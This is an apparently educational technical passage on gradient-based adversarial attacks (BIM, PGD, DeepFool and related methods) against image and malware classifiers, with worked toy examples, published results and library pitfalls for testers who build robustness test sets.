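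On their third dataset, DREBIN, full-budget BIM did worse than early-stopped BIM. DREBIN describes Android apps by features that are either 0 or 1, and the task is to recognise malware. Such features can't change in small steps, so they changed BIM to flip one feature per iteration, the one with the largest gradient entry. Early-stopped BIM reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 0%, with a mean L2 size of 1.00, so a single flip was generally enough. Full-budget BIM left an accuracy of 25%. Both versions follow the same path until the first error, so the apps in that 25% must have been misclassified at some point and then classified correctly again as the flips continued. A tester running full-budget BIM should check the final input or, better, save the misclassified input with the lowest margin along the way.

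### Results on Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using budgets from 2 to 128 and an Inception v3 network that had not been trained on attacked images. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then levelled off, as described in the FGSM section, before falling slowly from a budget of 32 to almost zero at 128. The researchers attribute this fall to noise so heavy that people can't recognise the pictures either.

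BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 but stopped improving after that. The paper doesn't explain why. A shortage of nearby errors can't be the reason, because a third attack in the same paper, the *iterative least-likely class method*, overturned most correct classifications even at fairly small budgets. This attack is the many-step form of the least-probable-class variant in the FGSM section, with BIM's step size and number of iterations.

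A more likely reason is that some pixels don't reach the limit, so raising it doesn't affect them. In example images with a budget of 32, Kurakin and colleagues observed that the iterative methods didn't always end on the edge of the permitted range. A pixel whose gradient entry keeps changing sign moves back and forth, as $x_2$ does in the toy classifier. This explanation is an inference from the algorithm, and nobody tested it in that experiment. BIM's ceiling near 48 also matters little in practice, since it is well above the budgets of 16 or less at which people see the change as slight noise or don't notice it.

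The paper gives exact figures for smaller samples of 102 random images, some of which were printed after the attack for a test with a phone camera. The table shows the model's accuracy on the digital images before and after each attack. The success rates are lower bounds, calculated as in the FGSM section.

| Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy before and after FGSM | FGSM success rate, at least | Accuracy before and after BIM | BIM success rate, at least |
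|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.6%, 35.3% | 51% | 74.5%, 28.4% | 62% |
| 4 | 77.5%, 33.3% | 57% | 74.5%, 12.7% | 83% |
| 8 | 77.5%, 30.4% | 61% | 73.5%, 26.5% | 64% |
| 16 | 85.3%, 36.3% | 57% | 81.4%, 28.4% | 65% |

At a budget of 4, FGSM left 33.3% of the images correctly classified and BIM left 12.7%. This is the widest gap among the four budgets, and it probably overstates BIM's advantage. Each combination of attack and budget had its own random sample, which is why the accuracies before the attack differ, and each figure has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points. The averages over the four budgets, 33.8% for FGSM and 24.0% for BIM, summarize BIM's advantage more fairly.

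The *top-5* results show a clearer difference. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. After FGSM with a budget of 16, the model misclassified 65 of the 102 images, and in 23 of those the true class was still among the top five. After BIM with the same budget, it misclassified 73, and the true class was still among the top five in only 3. BIM pushed the true class much further down the ranking than FGSM did.

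Neither FGSM nor BIM controls which wrong class the model chooses. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this can produce what Kurakin and colleagues call uninteresting mistakes, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They designed the least-likely class method to produce stranger mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. A tester who uses BIM but cares only about serious confusions has to filter the errors afterwards.

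### Projected gradient descent

PGD, which the FGSM section compared with one-step changes, is nearly the same algorithm as BIM. *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* (2020) credits Madry and colleagues with showing that BIM is a form of projected descent on the negative loss. Descending the negative loss means increasing the loss, and "projected" means that the algorithm returns to the nearest permitted point after each step, which BIM's clipping function does for an L-infinity limit.

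The usual difference between BIM and PGD is that BIM starts at the seed, while PGD starts at a random point within the budget around it. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of another attack library, describes the library's BIM implementation as PGD with an L-infinity limit and no random start.

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls PGD a stronger variant of BIM. PGD with a single random start isn't necessarily stronger, because the start may lie in an unhelpful direction. In the original toy classifier, PGD might start at (−0.4, 0.6). After five steps of 0.25 it reaches (0.85, 0.35), where the margin is −3.465, compared with BIM's −4.625. Two more steps bring the margin to −4.665, slightly better than BIM's.

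PGD starts from a random point, so the tester can try again if an attempt fails. BIM has no random element, so if it fails on a seed once, it will fail every time with the same settings. PGD can start from ten different points and may succeed from one of them. It can also produce several errors from one seed. A random start also helps when the gradient at the seed is misleading, as it can be in models trained on one-step attacks. BIM's advantages are that it gives the same result on every run and doesn't waste steps on a bad start.

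Testers still use BIM alongside PGD. Li and colleagues (2026) and Liu and colleagues (2026) both include the two as separate attacks in their test sets. This adds less variety than two unrelated attacks would, because BIM and PGD are almost the same procedure. Liu's group combined images from four attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. In Li's test set, which uses five equally likely attacks, BIM and PGD together account for about two fifths of the attacked images. A prioritizer that handles this type of error well will therefore score higher on such a set than it would if each type counted once.

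### Who introduced BIM, and what Boundary Attack++ does

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced BIM in 2016, in the same paper as the Inception v3 experiment. The documentation of the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* correctly credits that paper but says the original version aimed at the least likely class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio present that as a separate method, and their BIM moves away from the true class.

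Citing Chen and Jordan (2019) as the source of BIM is a mistake. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) credits them with Boundary Attack++, a faster successor to the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They later renamed Boundary Attack++ to HopSkipJumpAttack, but the review lists the two names as different attacks.

Boundary Attack++ uses only the label that the model returns for each image, without access to its weights, gradients or probabilities. To make a misclassified starting image, it blends the seed with more and more random noise until the label changes. Each iteration first runs a binary search between the current image and the seed to find a point just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attack next adds many small random changes to that point and uses the labels to see which ones lead further into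 the wrong class, and from these it estimates the gradient's direction. Finally, it takes a step in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result. After the last iteration, another binary search brings the image back to the boundary. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the median L2 size of the perturbation was 0.56 after 1,000 runs of the model per image and 0.13 after 20,000.

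Full-budget BIM produces a different kind of error from Boundary Attack++. Boundary Attack++ starts far from the seed and works back towards it, finishing just past the boundary, where confidence is about 0.5 or lower. Full-budget BIM starts at the seed and keeps raising the loss after it crosses the boundary, reaching a confidence of 0.99 on the toy classifier. A tester who took BIM for a boundary attack would expect a prioritizer that ranks low-confidence inputs first to find these errors early, and might blame the prioritizer or suspect a bug when it ranked them late. Early-stopped BIM is closer to what that tester expects, although its last step can still take the input well past the boundary.

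## DeepFool: the shortest way across the decision boundary

In each iteration, DeepFool uses the model's scores and gradients to estimate the nearest point on the decision boundary and moves the input there. It stops once the predicted class changes. Unlike BIM, it doesn't require the tester to choose a step size or a maximum perturbation.

### Two classes and a linear margin

Suppose a model has two classes and a linear margin $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$. To reach the boundary, a change $\delta$ must bring the margin to zero, so $w \cdot \delta = -g(x)$. Any change consists of a part parallel to $w$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles has no effect on the margin and only adds length, so the shortest change doesn't have one. It must be a multiple of $w$, and solving for the multiple gives

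$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

This is the orthogonal projection of the seed onto the boundary, which is flat in a linear model.

The projection changes each input value in proportion to its weight, whereas FGSM changes them all by the same amount. The linear model from the FGSM section has 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and a seed margin of 4. If every weight has the same absolute value, the projection and the smallest successful FGSM step are identical, with an L2 size of 0.72. If half the weights have an absolute value of 0.19 and the other half 0.01, the FGSM step still has an L2 size of 0.72, but the projection's is only 0.54 because it barely changes the inputs with small weights.

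### More than two classes

With more classes, the predicted class $y$ has a boundary with each of the others. If the logits are linear and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$, the distance to the boundary between $y$ and $k$ is

$$\frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|w_k - w_y\|_2}.$$

DeepFool computes this ratio for every other class and projects onto the boundary with the smallest one.

The nearest boundary needn't be the one with the second most probable class. In the earlier example, the logits were 3 for coat, 1 for shirt and 0 for pullover. Suppose the weights for shirt differ from those for coat by a vector of norm 1, and the weights for pullover differ from them by a vector of norm 2. The boundary with shirt is then at distance 2/1 = 2, and the boundary with pullover at distance 3/2 = 1.5. DeepFool would therefore change the prediction from coat to pullover, even though pullover had the lowest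 logit.

### The procedure for curved models

A neural network's logits aren't linear, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace each one with its linear approximation at the current image, project, and repeat. For one seed, a tester would:

1. Run the model on the seed, confirm that the prediction is correct, and record the predicted class $y$.
2. Compute the logits at the current image and the gradient of each logit with respect to the input.
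3. For every other class $k$, compute $d_k = \nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$ and the ratio $|z_k - z_y| / \|d_k\|_2$. Choose the class with the smallest ratio.
4. Add $\dfrac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|d_k\|_2^2}\, d_k$ to the image, using the chosen class.
5. Run the model again. If it still predicts $y$, go back to step 2.
6. Multiply the total change by $1 + \eta$ and add the result to the seed.
7. Clip the image to the valid pixel range, run the model once more, and keep the image if the prediction differs from the true label.

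The published algorithm has no check of the true label and no clipping, but a tester needs both.

The factor $\eta$ in step 6 is the *overshoot*. Each projection aims at the boundary itself, so the iterations often converge to it without crossing. The original experiments used an overshoot of 0.02, which makes the change 2% longer. In a linear model, this changes a seed's margin from 4 to −0.08. If there are two classes, the model then misclassifies the input with a confidence of only about 0.52.

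With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, the standard way to find where a function equals zero by following its slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that it usually took fewer than three iterations.

### DeepFool on the toy classifier

The toy classifier's margin is $4 - 8x_1 - 4x_2 + 6x_2^2$. At the seed, the margin is 4 and its gradient is (−8, −4), which has a squared norm of 80. The first change is therefore 4/80 times (8, 4), or (0.4, 0.2).

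| Stage | Point | Margin | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| First projection | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.24 | 0.447 |
| Second projection | (0.429, 0.206) | 0.0002 | 0.476 |
| After the overshoot | (0.437, 0.210) | −0.075 | 0.485 |

Neither projection causes an error. The linear approximation leaves out only the squared term, so a projection that changes $x_2$ by $s$ reduces the approximate margin to zero but leaves the real margin at $6s^2$, which can't be negative. The first projection has $s = 0.2$ and leaves 0.24, and the second has $s$ of about 0.006 and leaves 0.0002. Further projections would bring the margin closer to zero without making it negative, so only the overshoot crosses the boundary. In exact arithmetic the loop would never end, but an implementation can avoid this by limiting the number of iterations or by testing the lengthened change after each projection.

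If the squared term were $-6x_2^2$, the first projection would land on the same point, but the margin there would be −0.24, already past the boundary. DeepFool would stop after that one iteration and still add the overshoot, giving a final margin of −0.33 and a confidence of 0.58 in the wrong class.

On the original toy classifier, DeepFool makes a change with an L2 size of 0.485, and the final confidence is 0.519. FGSM makes a change of size 1.41 with a budget of 1, and of size 0.60 with its smallest successful budget, 0.423. Early-stopped BIM with a step size of 0.25 makes a change of size 0.71.

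DeepFool's change is also 4% longer than the shortest possible one, which has length 0.466 and reaches the boundary at about (0.447, 0.134). The overshoot accounts for about half of the excess. The rest comes from the first projection, which uses the gradient at the seed. Raising $x_2$ looks more effective there than it turns out to be, so that projection raises it too much, and later projections don't undo the extra increase.

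### The L-infinity version

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version that keeps the L-infinity norm small. It divides each score gap by the L1 norm of $d_k$, chooses the class with the smallest result, and changes the image by

$$\frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|d_k\|_1}\,\text{sign}(d_k).$$

On a linear model with two classes, this is an FGSM step with exactly the budget needed to reach the boundary.

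On the toy classifier, the first step raises both inputs by 4/12, or 0.333, and leaves a margin of 0.67. The gradient entry for $x_2$ is zero at that point, so the second step raises only $x_1$. It reaches the boundary at (0.417, 0.333), and no boundary point is closer to the seed in the L-infinity norm. The overshoot then increases the largest change to 0.425, slightly more than FGSM's 0.423. When the two methods are this close, the overshoot can enlarge the perturbation by more than the extra gradient reduces it.

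### The original comparison with FGSM

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on six networks. They divided the L2 norm of each change by the L2 norm of the image and averaged the results, so a relative size of 0.1 means that the change's norm is, on average, one tenth of the image's.

| Network and data | DeepFool relative size | FGSM relative size | DeepFool time | FGSM time |
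|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

The times are for one image, measured on a laptop for the first four networks and on a graphics card for the last two. DeepFool's changes were about 4 to 5 times smaller than FGSM's on the small networks and 13 to 25 times smaller on the ImageNet networks, but DeepFool took 4 to 10 times as long.

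The design of the comparison favours DeepFool. FGSM used a single budget, set just high enough for the model to misclassify 90% of the images, so it changed most images more than necessary, while DeepFool fitted its change to each image. The table also reports the L2 size of the changes, which FGSM doesn't try to keep small. When the researchers ran DeepFool's L-infinity version on the four smaller networks and measured L-infinity size, its advantage shrank to a factor of about 2 to 3.

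The gap still matters for labels. On LeNet, FGSM's average change was as long as the image itself, so it is hard to assume that every digit keeps its label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw indirect signs of a problem when they trained this LeNet for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on attacked images. Its error rate on ordinary test images fell from 1% to 0.8% with DeepFool's images but rose to 4.4% with FGSM's. They suggest that FGSM's images were too unlike real digits. To check this, they made DeepFool's changes two and three times as large, and the benefit of training on them shrank. They also show a 1 that the enlarged changes make look more like a real 7. Simply increasing the overshoot is therefore a risky way for a tester to get higher-confidence errors, because the correct label may change.

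### How close DeepFool gets to the minimum

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as a greedy algorithm that may not find the smallest change. But they believed its changes were good approximations of the smallest, partly because they were slightly smaller than those from an older, much slower optimisation method. That belief was reasonable in 2015, but it has not held up well for larger networks.

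Part of the evidence comes from a paper co-written by one of DeepFool's inventors. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) checked two properties that a minimal change must have. It must end on the boundary, so that any shortening restores the original prediction, and meet the boundary at a right angle.

For the first check, they gradually shortened DeepFool's changes to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The share of errors didn't fall sharply until the changes were down to about 90% of their original length, which a 2% overshoot can't explain. They suggest that DeepFool often stops well inside the wrong class, as it does on the toy classifier with the negative squared term.

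DeepFool did worse on the second check, which measured the cosine of the angle between its change and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For a minimal change, the cosine should be 1. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on a small LeNet, but only 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger residual network. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so most of the change ran along the boundary instead of towards it. The same researchers prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary of a two-class model, but they don't prove that this point is the nearest one.

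SuperDeepFool, a corrected version of the method, runs DeepFool until it reaches the boundary, then computes the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point. It keeps only the part of the total change that lies in that direction and runs DeepFool again if necessary to return to the boundary. On the toy classifier, where the minimum distance is 0.466, one correction reduces the distance from 0.476 to 0.470, and a second reduces it to 0.467.

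The gains on real networks were much larger. On a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the median L2 size of the changes fell from 0.26 with DeepFool to 0.09 with SuperDeepFool, while the average number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 25. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09, and the gradient computations rose from 23 to 37. I would put less weight on the exact CIFAR-10 ratio, because another table in the paper gives DeepFool 0.19 on what appears to be the same network. Even then, DeepFool's changes are about twice as large as necessary.

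A tester can remove some of the excess without changing the algorithm. A line search shortens the finished change until the model is about to return to its original answer, and it needs only forward passes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that this made DeepFool's changes 15–19% smaller on four CIFAR-10 networks. Most of the gap between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool remained, because a line search can't correct the direction of the change.

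This may not matter much to someone who only wants misclassified inputs. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L2 size of 0.26 is a root-mean-square change of about 1.2 brightness levels out of 255. A change a third as large would make little difference to the image's correct label.

DeepFool's tendency to find larger changes than necessary matters more when a tester uses their size to compare models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. DeepFool's median change was 0.40 without the layer and 0.90 with it, which suggests that max-pooling more than doubles the distance to the boundary. But SuperDeepFool's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. In the original DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had made the same complaint about FGSM, which exaggerated the effect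 of training on attacked images.

### Comparisons with a separate budget for each image

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes both FGSM and DeepFool as "much weaker" than PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its experiments didn't include DeepFool, so this reflects the field's opinion more than test results.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) directly tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that need a budget, they searched for the smallest successful one for each image, which removed the main unfairness of the original comparison. Their *optimality* score compares an attack's changes with the smallest that any of the attacks found for the same images. An attack that always matches the smallest change scores 100, and one that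 finds no errors within the relevant range scores 0.

The table shows results for the L2 norm on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. DDN is a later attack designed to find small L2 changes. The L2 version of FGSM takes a step proportional to the gradient.

| Attack and implementation | Images misclassified | Optimality | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, original code | 96.3% | 67.2 | 24 |
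| DeepFool, Foolbox | 100% | 67.2 | 80 |
| DeepFool, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 78.1% | 47.9 | 1,666 |
| L2 version of FGSM, Foolbox | 98.6% | 45.5 | 20 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 100% | 98.0 | 1,000 |

DeepFool clearly beats one-step FGSM here if the tester uses the original code or Foolbox, and it needs far fewer gradients than DDN. Strangely, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version used all 2,000 allowed passes and still left over a fifth of the images correctly classified. Cinà and colleagues ran the libraries with their default settings and don't explain this failure, so the cause could be the settings or the code.

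Averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences, Foolbox's DeepFool scored only 40.6, compared with 37.9 for the L2 version of FGSM. On one network, whose defence makes gradients unreliable, DeepFool caused every image to be misclassified but scored 0.9 because its changes were enormous compared with the best ones. This probably happened because DeepFool computes the length of each step from the gradient, so a misleading gradient can make a step much too long.

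In the L-infinity norm, the original ranking reverses. FGSM with a budget search averaged 62.9, compared with 46.8 for Foolbox's DeepFool. The defence with unreliable gradients again explains part of the gap. The averages imply that DeepFool was slightly ahead, at about 63 to 58, across the ordinary network and one of the networks trained on attacked images. BIM with a budget search scored 94.6, though it used nearly 1,000 gradients per image. BIM with a search is therefore a better choice than DeepFool for finding the smallest possible L-infinity changes.

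### Settings and mistakes that affect the test set

On the toy classifier, breaking the seed rule removes an error. Suppose the model misclassifies the point (0.5, 0.5) as B when its true class is A. One projection moves the point to about (0.441, 0.515), which the model classifies as A. With two classes, every successful run on a misclassified seed corrects an error in this way, and a program that counts changed predictions will record the correction as a success.

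DeepFool needs more computation when there are more classes. FGSM needs one gradient per image, but DeepFool's step 2 needs one for every class in every iteration, or 1,000 per iteration for ImageNet. According to the documentation of ARES, a library of attacks and defences, DeepFool therefore suits only tasks with few classes. An implementation can save time by considering only the most probable classes. The original experiments must have used some such shortcut, because DeepFool took only ten times as long as FGSM on GoogLeNet. If the nearest boundary belongs to a class that the shortcut leaves out, the change to the image will be larger than necessary.

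DeepFool's default settings vary between libraries, and so does the version of the method they select. ARES uses the L-infinity version by default, while MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.deep_fool* uses the L2 version. Both default to an overshoot of 0.02 and a limit of 50 iterations. CleverHans, another attack library, implements only the L2 version. Sample code for torchattacks has used a limit of 3 steps.

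A low iteration limit leaves the harder seeds correctly classified. On the toy classifier, one projection plus the overshoot reaches (0.408, 0.204), where the margin is still 0.17, so the attack fails with a limit of one iteration but succeeds with two. The overshoot matters just as much, because after two projections an overshoot of one millionth would leave the toy input correctly classified. A tester should therefore report the library and its version, the norm, the iteration limit, the overshoot and the number of classes considered.

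DeepFool should also receive logits, not softmax probabilities. Softmax flattens out when the model is confident, so its gradients are small and the linear approximation puts the boundary much too far away. If DeepFool uses probabilities on the toy classifier, the first projection goes to (2.73, 1.36), more than six times as far as with logits. The margin there is about −12, and the model is almost certain of the wrong class. The tester would have a misclassified input, but not one just across the boundary, which is what DeepFool is supposed to produce. ARES computes gradients of the logits, and CleverHans treats an ordinary function as one that returns logits. However, the example network in MindSpore's documentation defines a softmax layer, so copying an example without checking it is risky.

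DeepFool's projections can push pixel values outside their valid range. Clipping them back may cancel enough of the change to return the image across the boundary, which undoes the misclassification. Rounding to whole brightness levels can have the same effect. MindSpore's implementation sets no pixel range unless the user supplies one.

Cinà and colleagues also found a bug that crashes the torchattacks version if any label in a batch equals the number of classes. This can happen when a dataset numbers its ten classes from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9. The bug is less dangerous than the other mistakes because the tester notices it.

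## What sets the confidence of the misclassified input

An attack can turn the same seed into a misclassified input with 0.52 or 0.996 confidence. On a linear model with two classes, how far the attack moves the input past the decision boundary determines the confidence. With their usual settings, FGSM and BIM move the input as far as the tester's perturbation budget allows, while DeepFool stops just past the boundary. A tester can change these settings.

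### Two classes and a linear margin

Suppose a two-class model has the margin $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and an attack starts from a correctly classified seed with margin $m$. If the attack ends at a misclassified input with margin $g$, the model's confidence in the wrong class is $\sigma(-g)$, which depends only on the final margin.

FGSM lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and full-budget BIM ends at the same point. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the confidence in the wrong class is

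$$\sigma(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - m).$$

DeepFool finds the smallest change that brings the margin to zero, and the overshoot $\eta$ lengthens it by a factor of $1+\eta$. The margin falls by $(1+\eta)m$ in total and ends at $-\eta m$, so the confidence is

$$\sigma(\eta m).$$

For a seed margin of 4 and the usual overshoot of 0.02, this is $\sigma(0.08)$, or 0.52.

Early-stopped BIM lowers the margin by $\alpha\|w\|_1$ per step and stops as soon as the margin is negative. The model's confidence in the wrong class can therefore be anything from just over 0.5 up to $\sigma(\alpha\|w\|_1)$, depending on how far below zero the last step takes the margin.

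The table applies these formulas to the FGSM section's linear model, which has 3,072 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.1, so $\|w\|_1$ is 307.2. FGSM and both versions of BIM have a budget of 8/255, and BIM has a step size of 1/255.

| Seed margin | Seed confidence | FGSM or full-budget BIM | Early-stopped BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.9995 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
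| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | no error | no error | 0.55 |

As the seed's margin grows, the model misclassifies FGSM's inputs with less confidence, because more of the fixed shift goes into reaching the boundary. At a margin of 10, the shift is too small and the attack fails. With DeepFool, the model's confidence in the wrong class rises slightly as the margin grows, because the overshoot is a fixed fraction of the change to the input, which is longer for larger margins. A test set made with FGSM at one budget can therefore lack errors from the seeds that the model classified most confidently, while DeepFool still produces them.

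The formulas for FGSM and DeepFool are really one formula. Suppose an attack makes a change $k$ times as long as it needs to be to reach the boundary in its chosen direction. The margin is then $-(k-1)m$, and the confidence is

$$\sigma((k-1)m),$$

whatever the direction. DeepFool's default overshoot sets $k$ to 1.02. For the seed with a margin of 4, FGSM's smallest successful budget is about 0.013, so a budget of 8/255 means $k$ is about 2.4. If the tester instead set FGSM's budget 2% above the smallest successful one, the confidence would be 0.52, exactly as with DeepFool. FGSM's change would generally still have a larger L2 size, but nobody could tell the two attacks apart by the model's confidence.

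### More than two classes

With more classes, some probability can go to classes other than the leading two. Let $h$ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let $r$ be the total probability of all the remaining classes. The top two share what is left, $1-r$, in proportions that depend only on $h$:

$$p_{\text{first}} = (1-r)\,\sigma(h), \qquad p_{\text{second}} = (1-r)\,\sigma(-h).$$

At the boundary, $h$ is zero and each of the two classes has probability $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the total probability of the other classes. If $r$ is 0.3, the model predicts the wrong class with a confidence of about 0.35. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1, when they all tie.

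In the earlier example with logits of 3 for coat, 1 for shirt and 0 for pullover, DeepFool moved the image to the boundary between coat and pullover. The confidence there depends on how the same change affects the logit for shirt. If shirt stays 2 below coat, the probabilities at the boundary are 0.47 for coat, 0.47 for pullover and 0.06 for shirt. If the change also brings shirt to 0.5 below coat, which the weights in that example allow, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. DeepFool crosses to pullover in both cases, but the confidence differs by almost 0.1.

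*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over all the classes:

$$H = -(p_1\log_2 p_1 + \dots + p_n\log_2 p_n).$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. The two outcomes for the coat have entropies of 1.28 and 1.55 bits, but the gap between the top two probabilities is zero in both, so a tool that uses only that gap would treat them as equally uncertain.

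### Where the probability goes

DeepFool generally leaves the new class and the true class with the two highest probabilities, close to each other, because it crosses the boundary between those two classes. It doesn't control the probabilities of the other classes, which depend on the seed and the model.

FGSM and BIM work on the true class's probability. The gradient they use shows where the lost probability tends to go. For cross-entropy it is

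$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y).$$

Each wrong class $k$ contributes to the loss gradient in proportion to its current probability $p_k$. For the coat seed, shirt has a probability of 0.114 and pullover 0.042, so shirt has about 2.7 times the weight. FGSM takes a single step with these weights and may raise the probability of both classes. BIM recomputes the weights after every step. If shirt reaches 0.60 while pullover is at 0.05, shirt has 12 times the weight, and the next step mainly raises shirt's probability further. With enough steps, full-budget BIM tends to concentrate nearly all the probability in one wrong class.

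The top-5 results on Inception v3 fit this account, since the true class stayed in the top five far more often after FGSM than after BIM. The model's second-ranked class will often be the true one after DeepFool, sometimes after FGSM, and rarely after full-budget BIM.

Different attacks often push an image into the same wrong class. In *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021) ran 16 attack versions, including FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, against four ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images that all four classified correctly. In 52.2% of the 64,000 attempts, the network's prediction changed to the class it had ranked second for the seed. In another 12.2%, it changed to the third-ranked class, and 4.7% of attempts failed. On a given network, many images received the same wrong label from at least 15 of the 16 attack versions.

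One seed was a photograph of jeans. The network gave "miniskirt" a probability of 1.02% on the original and 99.34% after a version of PGD altered it, and 63 of the 64 combinations of attack and network produced that label. For images like this, the choice of attack changes how much probability the wrong class gets, but seldom which class it is. All 16 attacks use gradients, so this may not hold for attacks that don't.

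### The toy classifier with usual and unusual settings

The toy classifier has only two classes, so $r$ is zero and confidence alone describes the output. The next table lists the earlier results in order of increasing confidence.

| Input | Margin | L2 size | Confidence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, overshoot 0.02 | −0.075 | 0.49 | 0.519 | 1.00 |
| Early-stopped BIM, step size 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
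| FGSM, budget 1 | −2 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Seed (correctly classified) | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.13 |
| Full-budget BIM, budget 1 | −4.625 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The model is more confident in its wrong answer on the full-budget BIM input than in its correct answer on the seed. BIM also changed the seed less than FGSM did, measured in L2 distance, so a larger change doesn't always mean higher confidence. On a curved model, confidence depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

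It would be easy to read this table as a ranking of the methods. Other reasonable-looking settings turn it upside down:

| Attack and setting | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.425 | −0.016 | 0.504 |
| Full-budget BIM, budget 0.5, three iterations | −0.625 | 0.65 |
| DeepFool, overshoot 0.5 | −1.81 | 0.86 |
| DeepFool, overshoot 1 | −3.49 | 0.97 |

With the same model and seed, FGSM now produces the least confident error and DeepFool the most confident. The only change to the algorithms is in one or two numbers that the tester chooses.

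### Feinman's comparison of the two BIM versions

Security papers often describe attacks as producing confident errors. Dhaliwal and Shintre, for example, write that attacks lead to "an incorrect prediction with very high network confidence". Accuracy can't test this claim, because an error made with 0.51 confidence lowers it as much as one made with 0.99. Zarras and colleagues, like many others, compared attacks by accuracy, F1-score and misclassification rate, none of which measures confidence.

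Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compared FGSM with both versions of BIM and used the names BIM-A and BIM-B a year before Dhaliwal and Shintre. Feinman's team attacked only correctly classified images. They measured the model's uncertainty with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units and normally operates only during training. They left it on and ran the network 50 times on each image. If the 50 sets of probabilities varied a lot, the model was uncertain about that image.

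They then counted how often an attacked image had higher uncertainty than its seed. The MNIST network was a LeNet with 98.7% accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 network had 12 layers and 82.6% accuracy.

| Attack | MNIST, more uncertain than seed | MNIST mean L2 size | CIFAR-10, more uncertain than seed | CIFAR-10 mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 6.22 | 74.7% | 2.74 |
| Early-stopped BIM | 99.2% | 2.62 | 83.4% | 0.48 |
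| Full-budget BIM | 60.7% | 5.37 | 4.0% | 2.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the model became more uncertain about 83.4% of the images when the attack stopped at the first error, but only 4.0% when it ran to the end. Both versions reduced accuracy to 0.57%, so the difference doesn't show up in accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that the stopping rule affects confidence, because nothing else about the attack changed.

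The size of the change can't explain the result. Full-budget BIM's changes were smaller than FGSM's on average, yet FGSM raised the model's uncertainty on about three quarters of the images. Feinman and colleagues also added random noise of matching L2 size to the seeds. On CIFAR-10, the model was more uncertain about full-budget BIM's images than about the noisy ones in only 3.6% of cases, even though it misclassified the BIM images and the noise was harmless.

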